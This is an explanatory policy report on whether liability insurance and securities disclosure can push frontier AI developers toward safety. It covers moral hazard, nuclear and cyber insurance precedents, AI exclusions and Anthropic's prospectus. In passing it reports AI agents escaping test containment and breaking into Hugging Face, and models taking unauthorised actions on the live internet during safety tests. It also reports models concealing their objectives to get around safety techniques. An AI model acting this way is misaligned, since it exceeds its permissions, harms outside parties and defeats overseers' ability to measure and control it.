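Companies buy liability insurance because someone might sue them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state policy report, therefore warns that insurance probably won't work without liability.

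When a company applies for cover, the insurer assesses the risk and decides whether to accept it, at what price and on what conditions. This process, called underwriting, requires information. Product liability insurers ask manufacturers how they design and inspect their goods, and pollution insurers send engineers to examine landfills, according to the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*. The customer can get a lower price by taking precautions, or may have to take them to get any cover at all. If the customer lied in its application, the insurer can refuse to pay a later claim.

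In the earlier example, a developer's agent tests would cause $10 million of expected harm, or $2 million if it spent $3 million on containment. Under strict liability, an insurer that covered all this harm would charge about $10 million without the containment and $2 million with it, plus overheads and profit. The developer would save $8 million in premiums by spending $3 million. The premium works much like the tax on expected harm that Shavell considered, except that an insurer estimates the risk and loses money if its estimate is too low.

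This works only if the insurer can check the containment. If it charges the same premium either way, the developer saves $3 million by doing nothing, and the insurer's expected losses rise by $8 million. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss.

Insurers reduce moral hazard by leaving part of the loss with the customer, for example through a deductible, the amount the customer pays before the insurer pays anything. In the example, an escape costs $200 million and the containment lowers its probability from 5% to 1%. With a $20 million deductible, the containment would save the developer only 4% of $20 million, or $800,000, on average, so it still wouldn't be worth its $3 million cost. The deductible would have to exceed $75 million for the containment to be worth buying.

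A policy limit, the most the insurer will pay, can have a similar effect. If the limit were $100 million, the developer would bear the other $100 million itself, and the containment would save it $4 million. But a judgment-proof developer could not pay losses above the limit, so the risk of them would not make it more careful.

Insurers also face adverse selection, meaning the riskiest customers are often the most eager to buy. Suppose an insurer can't tell a developer with $2 million of expected losses from one with $10 million, and charges both $6 million. The safer developer may decide to go without cover, leaving the insurer with a customer whose expected losses exceed its premium.

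Insurance is therefore most likely to reduce harm when accidents are frequent enough to price, insurers can share data and observe the precautions that matter, and customers can't easily do without cover. Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, gives home insurance as an example of the last condition, because most people need a mortgage to buy a home and lenders require the insurance. A very rich AI developer is freer than a homebuyer to refuse an insurer's terms and pay for its own losses.

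### The dispute over regulation by insurance

The law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments do. In their account, a company knows which precautions it has taken, but an insurer with claims from many customers may know better how much each precaution helps. Insurers also have a stronger incentive than officials to be accurate, because insurers lose money on bad estimates.

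Ben-Shahar and Logue also think insurers have reasons to prevent accidents. Once a customer has paid its premium, every accident avoided saves the insurer money, and cheaper cover attracts more customers. Insurers can offer discounts for a range of precautions, so each customer can choose the ones worth taking in its circumstances, whereas a government rule usually requires the same precaution from everyone.

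Ben-Shahar and Logue's condensed article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives many examples. American car insurers fund a research institute that crash-tests new models, and have often given 20% discounts for a device that helps recover stolen cars. The most relevant evidence comes from insurance for workplace injuries, where premiums depend partly on each employer's accident record. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite some direct evidence that this pricing has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms.

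In a 2022 reply, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz object that insurers who fight moral hazard are mostly limiting a problem that insurance itself creates. In the containment example, the threat of damages would have persuaded an uninsured developer to spend the $3 million anyway, so an insurer that inspects the containment merely restores the care that its own policy had discouraged. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Abraham and Schwarcz regard deductibles as an absence of insurance, and so not as evidence that insurance improves safety.

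This objection is strong where liability already works well. It is weaker where companies can't pay for the harm they might cause, or where competition and overconfidence make them careless. In those cases, an insurer could reduce risk more than the threat of damages does alone. But a company that would never pay the full damages has little reason to buy full cover unless a law requires it.

Abraham and Schwarcz also doubt that competing insurers will invest much in prevention. If one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower premium and benefit from the reduced risk. A single insurer for the whole industry avoids this problem, and so does a mutual, which its customers own. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that insurers can even profit from danger. For instance, when they pay ransoms to hackers, they help fund more attacks, which increase demand for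 cover. Other scholars dispute that insurers deliberately keep risks high.

A more serious problem is that insurers pay for their customers' legal liability, which can differ from the harm those customers cause. Insurers can save money by helping customers hide damaging information or fill out safety checklists that change little. Negligence law makes this worse, because courts often judge a company's care against common practice in its industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that an insurer covering a whole industry might then prefer its customers to keep their standards low. Strict liability would give insurers more reason to favour real precautions over legal manoeuvres.

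### Cars, pollution and steam boilers

Experience outside AI supports each side in some industries. The four conditions held to very different degrees:

| Condition | Cars | Steam boilers | Nuclear plants | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent accidents | Yes | Yes, in the nineteenth century | No | Yes, but attackers change their methods |
| Visible precautions | Partly, with monitoring | Yes, on inspection | Yes, on inspection | Poorly, through questionnaires |
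| Shared data | Yes | Yes, through a specialist insurer | Yes, through a single pool | Limited |
| Cover hard to avoid | Yes, in most states | No | Yes, by federal law | Usually not |

Even car insurance, which meets most of the conditions, has mixed results. One American study found that drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for possible discounts were already safer than average, and then became 30% safer. Another found strong evidence that buying car insurance created moral hazard. Monitoring may explain much of the difference, but it was voluntary, so the drivers who accepted it may also have been unusually willing to improve.

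Evidence from pollution insurance suggests that frequent accidents may matter less than expected in determining whether insurance makes companies safer. Studies of small, routine pollution found that insurance had a weak benefit or even made companies more careless, while studies of large oil spills and leaking storage tanks found that it reduced harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* plausibly attributes this difference to insurers devoting much more effort to a few large policies than to many small ones. People in the industry told its author that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention.

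Steam boilers are a classic example of an insurer inspecting what it insures. Boiler explosions were common in the nineteenth century, and one on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,100 people in April 1865. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened the next year. Its inspectors looked for faults such as corrosion, and its magazine published lists of explosions that others could learn from. Boilers became much safer, but the insurer's contribution is hard to separate from the effects of better steel, a Massachusetts boiler law of 1907 and a national engineering code published in 1915.

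### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring a rare catastrophe. In the 1950s, electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors because a single accident could ruin them. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the industry's liability and required operators of large reactors to carry as much private insurance as the market would offer.

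Each US nuclear site now has $500 million of private liability insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.1 million in 2025. If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owners of all 95 participating reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. With a 5% surcharge and the site's own insurance, the total available is about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether to compensate the remaining victims. Because every owner may have to pay for an accident at someone else's plant, each has a financial interest in the safety of the other plants.

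A pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all the private liability cover. Serious accidents are too rare for ordinary statistical pricing, so the pool relies on its underwriters' judgment and spreads the risk over the whole industry and many years, as Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, explain. (The pool itself supplied much of their account.)

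The nuclear insurers' pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and can charge more for those it considers riskier. Its ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers were assuming about one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while the government estimated one in every 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

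The insurers evidently judged the risk well, but it is harder to tell whether they reduced it, because federal inspectors examine the same plants and operators have their own expensive reactors to protect. Every large commercial reactor must carry the insurance, so there is no uninsured group for comparison.

The system has been durable. The pool paid about $71 million for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, then raised its limit from $140 million to $160 million. Several member companies left after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, but the pool still raised its limit to $300 million in 2003. Congress has extended its authority to cover new reactors until the end of 2065.

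American nuclear insurance is small compared with the damage the worst disasters can cause. After inflation, the $60 million of private cover available in 1957 was worth more than the $450 million available in 2019. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while the Price-Anderson Act would cap liability for a similar American accident involving three reactors at $47.8 billion. Critics of the act call the cap an unjustified subsidy. The $16.3 billion available for a single nuclear accident would cover less than 2% of the damage from a $1 trillion pathogen attack.

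An AI version would also need an act of Congress, because the nuclear system depends on compulsory insurance and a legal duty to contribute to other companies' losses. Such insurance can strengthen a safety statute, but developers would not be subject to it unless Congress acted.

Insurers have done much worse with disasters they had not considered. Before September 11, American commercial policies typically covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Insurers can at least already identify the danger of an AI-assisted pathogen attack, but a policy written today could still cover another AI disaster that nobody has thought to price.

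### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest comparison for the break-in at Hugging Face. In October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market. Officials hoped insurers would learn which protections worked and reward companies for using them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the market grew but did little to improve security.

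Insurers rely mainly on questionnaires that ask, for example, whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. A company can truthfully answer yes even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers base premiums on revenue and industry rather than security. An AI developer whose premium is set this way would not lower it by spending $3 million on containment.

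Insurers could inspect customers more thoroughly, but they fear losing them to rivals with easier applications (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). Insurers can also end up with incomplete claims files, because the lawyers they provide after an attack sometimes don't want a record of which protections were missing.

Insurers have nonetheless made money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that two large attacks in 2017 cost them about $3.06 billion, yet claims that year came to only 32.4% of premiums. Losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and later returned to normal. The article attributes the rise to the pandemic, which pushed many employees into poorly secured remote work. But Schwarcz and Wolff date an unexpected surge in ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020, so the pandemic probably doesn't explain the whole rise.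 Insurers could have made these profits by collecting enough in premiums, without making any customer more secure.

The best argument that cyber insurers improved security is that they helped make multi-factor authentication standard, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* claims. Some insurers do require it as a condition of cover. It is a real precaution, and an insurer could similarly require AI developers to keep test machines off the internet. But companies had other reasons to adopt multi-factor authentication, and neither side of this debate has compared attacks on insured companies with attacks on similar uninsured ones.

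A lack of data would be at least as big a problem for AI insurance as it was for cyber insurance, because insurers can't learn from intrusions that victims never notice. Schwarcz and Wolff regret that the federal government waited until 2022 to pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. They support California's incident-reporting law for AI partly because it could give insurers the kind of records they lacked for cyberattacks.

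## What insurers offer and refuse AI developers

In 2025 and 2026, many American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Most news about these exclusions concerns companies that use AI, such as a builder whose staff draft contracts with a chatbot. Frontier developers can buy some insurance, but far less than they might one day owe.

### AI exclusions in ordinary policies

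Older business policies often cover losses from AI because they don't mention it. Insurers call this "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it with the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when insurers realised that general policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. They excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms on which most American insurers base their general liability policies. These policies cover a business that injures people or damages property. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes:

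| Form | Cover it changes | Harm it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel) |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) for product liability removes cover for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI. Its definition of generative AI includes any model that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses", according to *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, a guide for the construction industry by the law firm Cohen Seglias.

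A construction company that accepts a generative AI exclusion in its general liability policy is still covered for collapsing scaffolding, which is a much bigger risk than its chatbot. But nearly everything OpenAI and Anthropic sell is generative AI, so the same exclusion would remove almost all of their general liability cover.

Some insurers have gone further than ISO. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Under that wording, an insurer could refuse to pay even if a plaintiff had only alleged that AI was involved. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, by Fenwick, a law firm that advises technology companies, finds similarly broad exclusions in policies that protect directors and officers from lawsuits. Fenwick considers cyber policies the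 most stable source of AI cover for now.

The available figures show how many insurers have asked to exclude AI, but not how many do. CSIS counts more than 60 that filed for exclusions in 2026, and cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. AIG obtained the option but says it has no current plans to use it. In August, *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* said insurers had moved from "discussing to implementing" exclusions, but a month later *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI. Exclusions are probably still in force in only a minority of policies, and the next round of renewals will show more clearly how common they are.

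One widely cited chart makes the gap in AI coverage look larger than it is. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of policy in October 2025 and marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But a business needs only one suitable policy for each risk, and employment insurance is not meant to cover patent disputes, whether or not they involve AI.

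### Policies that cover AI, and their conditions

The exclusions create an opening for specialist insurers, as Trout, who works for one of them, points out. Most of these specialists serve businesses that use or sell AI products:

| Provider | What the policy covers | Highest reported limit per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that performs worse than an agreed target | Not reported |
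| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false output and regulatory violations | $25 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Harm from AI products, including agents | $50 million |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | Not reported |

AXA XL, a large insurer, sells an add-on to its cyber policy for companies that develop or run their own generative models. It covers corrupted training data, infringement of usage rights and violations of the EU AI Act. A frontier developer might find this useful, but a pathogen attack would cause different kinds of loss.

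Specialist insurers attach conditions. Munich Re agrees on a target accuracy or error rate with the customer, and tested one mortgage-screening tool itself before insuring it. Beazley's underwriters ask customers how they govern AI. These checks can make an AI product more reliable, but insurers can't use them to judge whether a developer could stop an agent from escaping during a test.

AIUC comes closest to asking about catastrophic risk. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, combines outside audits with repeated technical tests, and includes safeguards against cyberattacks and against help with biological and other weapons. But the standard is designed to reassure businesses that buy agents, and a developer could meet it for a product on sale without changing how they contain an unreleased model.

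No insurer is publicly known to require a frontier developer to test for dangerous capabilities, isolate its experiments or secure its model weights. Insurance contracts are usually private, so OpenAI's or Anthropic's insurers may have negotiated such terms without the public knowing. Even then, competitors could not see the terms and follow them as a standard.

Insurers would also struggle to check compliance. Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos model because the model is skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers cannot evaluate frontier models because of restricted releases and public tests that are too easy for the best models. Withholding a dangerous model is meant to reduce catastrophic risk, but it could make the developer harder to insure. The obvious solution is to let an insurer's experts examine the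 model confidentially, as nuclear insurers' engineers inspect power plants.

### What cover OpenAI and Anthropic have

The best information on OpenAI's insurance is more than a year old. Criddle and Harris (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement.

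OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims and discussed creating a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for cyber and social media risks. OpenAI told the Financial Times it had no captive at the time and would not comment on future plans. CSIS writes that Anthropic has reportedly explored creating one too, but the Financial Times article mentions only OpenAI in connection with a captive.

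A captive insurer sets aside money for claims, but the loss stays within the corporate group. If OpenAI put $1 billion into a captive and a court awarded $3 billion against the company, OpenAI would still have to find the other $2 billion. The captive's managers could inspect OpenAI's containment and charge it more for weak safeguards, but they would answer to OpenAI. An outside insurer would be more independent, so it matters whether a captive passes some of its risk on to other insurers.

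Anthropic's position is better documented because it plans to sell shares to the public and filed a prospectus on October 26 as part of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic warns in the prospectus that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents, according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). It adds that a single insurer, or even the entire industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

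Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, so the warning does not mean that Anthropic expects a catastrophe. But it is consistent with what Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times, that the insurance industry doesn't yet have enough capacity for companies that provide AI models. Insurers' main fear is that a fault in one popular model could harm thousands of businesses, which would all claim at once.

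Past losses give insurers little help in setting premiums. CSIS notes that false statements by Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion. These amounts are too far apart for their average to be useful.

Sellers reports that the prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' legal losses without an upper limit, and rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance. How strongly the indemnities encourage safety depends on what they cover. CSIS finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google generally promise to protect business customers from intellectual property claims, but those promises do not cover wrongful death or AI-driven cyberattacks.

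Anthropic's insurance did not cover the whole copyright settlement, and Criddle and Harris reported that the company was partly using its own funds. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has $131 billion on hand, about 87 times the settlement, so it could afford to pay the uninsured part.

### Whether refusal is a form of pressure

Insurers might make AI safer even by refusing to cover it. Tech Policy Press argues that if AI proves too risky to insure, the industry will have a clear incentive to develop better safety standards, and the market will reward companies that meet them. CSIS is more worried about the effect on businesses that use AI, many of which would treat an uninsurable activity as if it were illegal.

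CSIS uses Iranian oil exports to show how powerful a refusal of insurance can be. In 2012, the United States and its European allies cut those exports by denying tankers access to liability insurance. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so uninsured tankers had almost nowhere to unload.

No American law requires frontier developers to insure a model before training it, and investors have invested $141 billion in Anthropic despite the gaps in its insurance. Business customers could insist on insurance, as they often do with other suppliers, but they have only a handful of frontier developers to choose from. CSIS reports that large customers routinely accept contract terms from AI developers that they would refuse from anyone else. OpenAI's standard terms, for instance, limit its total liability to a business customer to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

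An exclusion in a customer's policy puts little pressure on the developer. If a hospital loses its AI cover and a model's error injures a patient, the hospital may have to pay most of the damages itself. It might stop using AI, which would cost the developer a sale. But the developer could win it back by making its product more reliable at medical tasks, without improving its security or containment.

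A rich developer can also go uninsured, and this objection to relying on insurers for pressure has grown much stronger within a year. During the copyright case against Anthropic, its lawyers described the possible damages as "potentially business-threatening". By October 2025 the company had raised a little over $30 billion, and it now has more than four times that amount on hand.

An uninsured developer still faces the threat of damages, without the moral hazard that a badly priced policy creates. But society loses an outsider with money at stake who can inspect the developer before an accident.

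Blanket refusals also fail to distinguish careful companies from careless ones. If insurers exclude all generative AI, excellent containment doesn't help a developer get cover. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published by the OECD's AI policy site, proposes that insurers offer conditional cover and charge less to companies with good safeguards. This gives developers a better incentive than exclusion does. But the article takes cyber insurance as its model, and most cyber insurers don't charge less for good security.

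Discounts on today's small policies could pay only for cheap precautions. Suppose a developer buys $300 million of cover for $15 million a year, or 5% of the amount covered. A 20% discount would save it $3 million, enough to pay for the containment in the earlier example. But a company with billions in revenue would not delay a new model by two months to save that much.

### Proposals to expand insurance

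Most proposals to make insurance a stronger influence on developers would need government action, so they would supplement legislation instead of replacing it.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now works on its dangers, wants governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as they do with nuclear operators. If an insurer doubted a developer's safeguards and refused cover, the developer would have to improve them or stop, because it could not legally operate uninsured.

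Congress would have difficulty choosing how much coverage to require. If it required only the $300 million that OpenAI may already have, developers would hardly notice. If it required $20 billion, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes as largely feasible for insurers, it would probably have to wait for the market to grow or accept that some developers would have to stop work. Insurers would then decide which companies could train frontier models. Some people would welcome that result, but it would be a licensing system and they should defend it as such.

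An industry pool like the one for nuclear plants could raise more money. If five developers each promised to contribute $20 billion after an accident at any of them, the pool would have $100 billion, enough to cover a tenth of the damage from a $1 trillion pathogen attack. But to monitor one another effectively, the developers would have to examine their rivals' most valuable secrets. An independent team of inspectors could do the monitoring and keep those secrets, but the developers would have to trust it.

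Under a state backstop, the government pays losses above the amount private insurers can bear. Britain helped set up a terrorism insurance pool, Pool Re, in 1993 after bombings in London drove insurers out of that market. The United States created a federal backstop for terrorism in 2002. Such schemes keep insurance available, but a developer whose worst losses fall on taxpayers has less reason to prevent them unless the government charges for the protection or sets safety conditions.

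CSIS doubts that the nuclear system would transfer easily to AI. Reactors sit in known places under a single regulator, whereas a defect in one AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in different industries. This is a serious problem for insuring AI users, but less so for insuring frontier developers, which are few and well known. A law could cover developers first and their customers later.

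In its September 2026 paper, CSIS recommends four measures:

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Relevance to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| A federal database of AI incidents, modelled on confidential reporting in aviation | Insurers lack data on how often losses occur and how large they are | High if developers report escapes and near misses |
| A working group of federal officials and state insurance regulators | Exclusions could become standard before anyone agrees on alternatives | Low, because it mainly concerns businesses that use AI |
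| A federal backstop, prepared now and introduced in stages | Private insurers cannot absorb losses that strike everywhere at once | Depends on the conditions for joining |
| Licensed independent verifiers, with standards they can audit | Insurers cannot see whether a customer's safeguards work | High if the standards cover containment and security |

CSIS considers the database the cheapest measure and the foundation for the other three. It could help even if no insurer covered a frontier developer, because regulators and other developers could learn from its reports. The independent verifiers resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, and an insurer could rely on their findings instead of building its own team of AI experts.

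The paper's main aim is to speed up AI adoption, and CSIS expects better safety to help. But the goals of adoption and safety can diverge. China's government issued guidelines in March 2026 to expand insurance for AI and other priority technologies, with the stated purpose of speeding their spread. Cheap, state-supported cover could encourage companies to take more risks if it came without strict inspections.

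### The three test cases

Insurers are most likely to pay claims over a chatbot user's death. Families' claims are for bodily injury, which general and product liability policies ordinarily cover, and the damages may fall within the policy limits. The chief executive of Testudo told S&P Global that many insurers don't realise they could be exposed to such suits. For deaths before 2026, an insurer may have to pay under an older policy that doesn't mention AI. New policies that include ISO's product liability exclusion would not provide that cover.

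An insurer worried about these suits could ask for age checks and better responses to users in crisis. That would add to the pressure from families and state attorneys general, but it would not push developers to reduce catastrophic risk.

Insurers could add the most pressure in cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where the loss was small enough to insure and an underwriter could require a simple precaution, such as keeping test machines off the internet. Instead, the industry is preparing to withdraw coverage. CSIS reports that on July 10, 11 days before OpenAI accepted responsibility for the attack, the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

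Existing policies may not clearly cover an escaped agent. Coverage under some cyber policies depends on who counts as a "user", and an insurer could argue that the word means only employees and contractors. A July report by AIUC, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither mentioned nor priced it. AIUC sells insurance specifically for AI agents, so it has an interest in a large estimate. But if the estimate is even roughly right, few companies pay a lower premium for containing their agents well.

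A victim's insurer could still put pressure on a developer. Insurers that pay a claim can usually sue whoever caused the loss to recover the money, and they have more experience of litigation than most victims. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI to rely on. It asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million in computing power for community defences, but CSIS reported in September that OpenAI had not agreed.

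Better data could eventually persuade insurers to cover escaped agents. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs, or about 8%. Underwriters could begin to work with that frequency, but the damage is harder to estimate because most incidents so far have cost little.

Private insurance is close to irrelevant to a mass-casualty attack. OpenAI's reported $300 million in coverage would pay 0.03% of a $1 trillion loss, and all of Anthropic's cash would pay 13%. An insurer with a $300 million limit would pay the same amount for a $1 billion disaster as for a $1 trillion one, so it has no financial reason to distinguish between them. A government backstop could compensate more of the victims, but it would make an attack less likely only if developers had to prove their safeguards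 worked before joining.

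## Investors and the disclosure of risk

Shareholders lose money when a developer has to pay damages that no insurer covers, so they have some reason to care how it manages risk. Many more people came to have that reason in November 2026, when Anthropic offered the public 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The company itself sold about 956 million of them, raising roughly $79 billion before fees.

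### What securities law requires

American securities law lets a company sell shares in a very dangerous business as long as it describes the danger honestly. Before its first public offering, a company files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. The form includes risk factors, which warn investors about what could harm the company. Once its shares are listed, the company updates these warnings in an annual report called a 10-K. According to *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026), from the law firm newsletter The Pomerantz Monitor, the SEC has adopted no disclosure rules specific to AI, so the general rules apply.

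Companies must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would want to know about before deciding. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about secret merger talks, the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and magnitude. The test resembles Learned Hand's formula for negligence. A 1% chance of an accident that wiped out a $1.5 trillion company would cost its shareholders $15 billion on average, which is plainly material.

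Unlike Hand's formula, materiality counts only harm to investors. One chatbot user's death would probably not affect the value of a company that size. Even a pathogen attack that did $1 trillion of damage would count only to the extent that it reduced the shares' value.

Investors can sue a company that misleads them. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can recover losses from a materially false or misleading registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For statements made at other times, shareholders usually rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which requires them to prove deliberate or reckless deception. A 1995 statute protects forecasts that come with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It does not cover initial public offerings, but judges have developed a similar doctrine for those, so a company gains legal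 protection by warning more in either case.

None of this requires a company to reduce a risk. If a developer knows that its agents could escape a test environment, it can spend $3 million on better containment, as in the earlier example, or have a lawyer add a paragraph about this to the risk factors. Both options satisfy securities law, but adding the paragraph costs much less.

The law is more useful for exposing events that have already happened. In 2018, Alphabet discovered that a software bug had exposed the data of Google+ users, but it kept referring investors to older warnings that such problems might occur. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that such a warning can mislead investors when the event has already happened, and Alphabet paid $350 million in 2024 to settle the case. A frontier developer that sells shares to the public therefore takes a legal risk if it describes model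 escapes as merely possible after one has occurred.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026. Risk factors fill about 94 of its roughly 300 pages, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). They run to 69,800 words, more than four times as many as in the filing for Meta's initial offering, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

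The warning that drew the most attention is that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the full sentence, in which Anthropic attributes this concern to people "within our organization" as well as to researchers, regulators and others. Elsewhere, chief executive Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The sentence in the prospectus gives no probability, although probability is one of the two factors in the Supreme Court's test.

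Journalists called the warnings extreme, but Mowshowitz thought they were too mild. He complained that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Both reactions are reasonable, because no ordinary company would write such a sentence about existential risk, but it is vaguer than what Anthropic's chief executive has said in public.

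The passages on loss of control are more specific. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. The company warns that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. It also reports that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure their alignment.

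Mills reports that Anthropic also disclosed its models' intrusions into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had already published an account of them, so investors learned little new. But its lawyers avoided Alphabet's mistake of presenting a risk as merely hypothetical by writing that the company's safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

These admissions may matter more in other lawsuits than to investors. Anthropic has told the SEC in its prospectus that its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to people developing chemical or biological weapons. After an attack with such a weapon, a plaintiff could cite the prospectus to show that the company had foreseen the misuse.

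In its disclosure of political risks, Anthropic treats one of its own safeguards as a danger to the business. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after it refused to allow uses for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warns that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection, however the courts finally rule.

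Anthropic also warns investors that it could fall behind. Its success depends largely on having the best models, and it concedes that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. In Mowshowitz's reading, the business plan relies on AI that helps build better AI, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to rivals otherwise. A shareholder who read all 94 pages carefully could conclude that the company should move faster.

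### What other developers disclose

SpaceX, which owns xAI, also filed to sell shares to the public in 2026. Its filing has 38 pages of risk factors, less than half as many as Anthropic's, according to Moneywise's *SpaceX's IPO filing has a whopping 38 pages of risk factors*. SpaceX's amended filing, the *S-1/A*, lists California's and New York's frontier AI laws among the rules that could raise the company's costs and delay or halt new products.

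SpaceX also shows that a company can disclose a product's risks to investors and keep offering the product. It tells investors that the "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode of its chatbot Grok carry heightened risks, including explicit images of people who did not consent. Authorities in several countries are investigating such images, and SpaceX acknowledges that it has already lost access to some markets. It was still offering both modes when it filed, and describes them as a way to give users more flexibility.

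Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have disclosed AI risks for longer, mostly as threats to products and reputation. Alphabet warned in early 2019 that AI products could create new ethical and legal problems. Microsoft's annual reports have mentioned flawed algorithms, biased data and harmful output for years, and Meta's report for 2024 lists misinformation, toxicity and cybersecurity among the risks of its AI work. The D&O Diary, a blog about the liability of directors and officers, compared 26 companies' filings from the 2025 season and found that Alphabet and Meta had begun to present AI as an operational risk, emphasizing the huge spending needed to keep up.

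Part of the difference comes from materiality. Anthropic sells little besides AI, while Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising. The same dangerous model could therefore be a larger risk to Anthropic's investors than to Alphabet's, even if it endangered the public equally.

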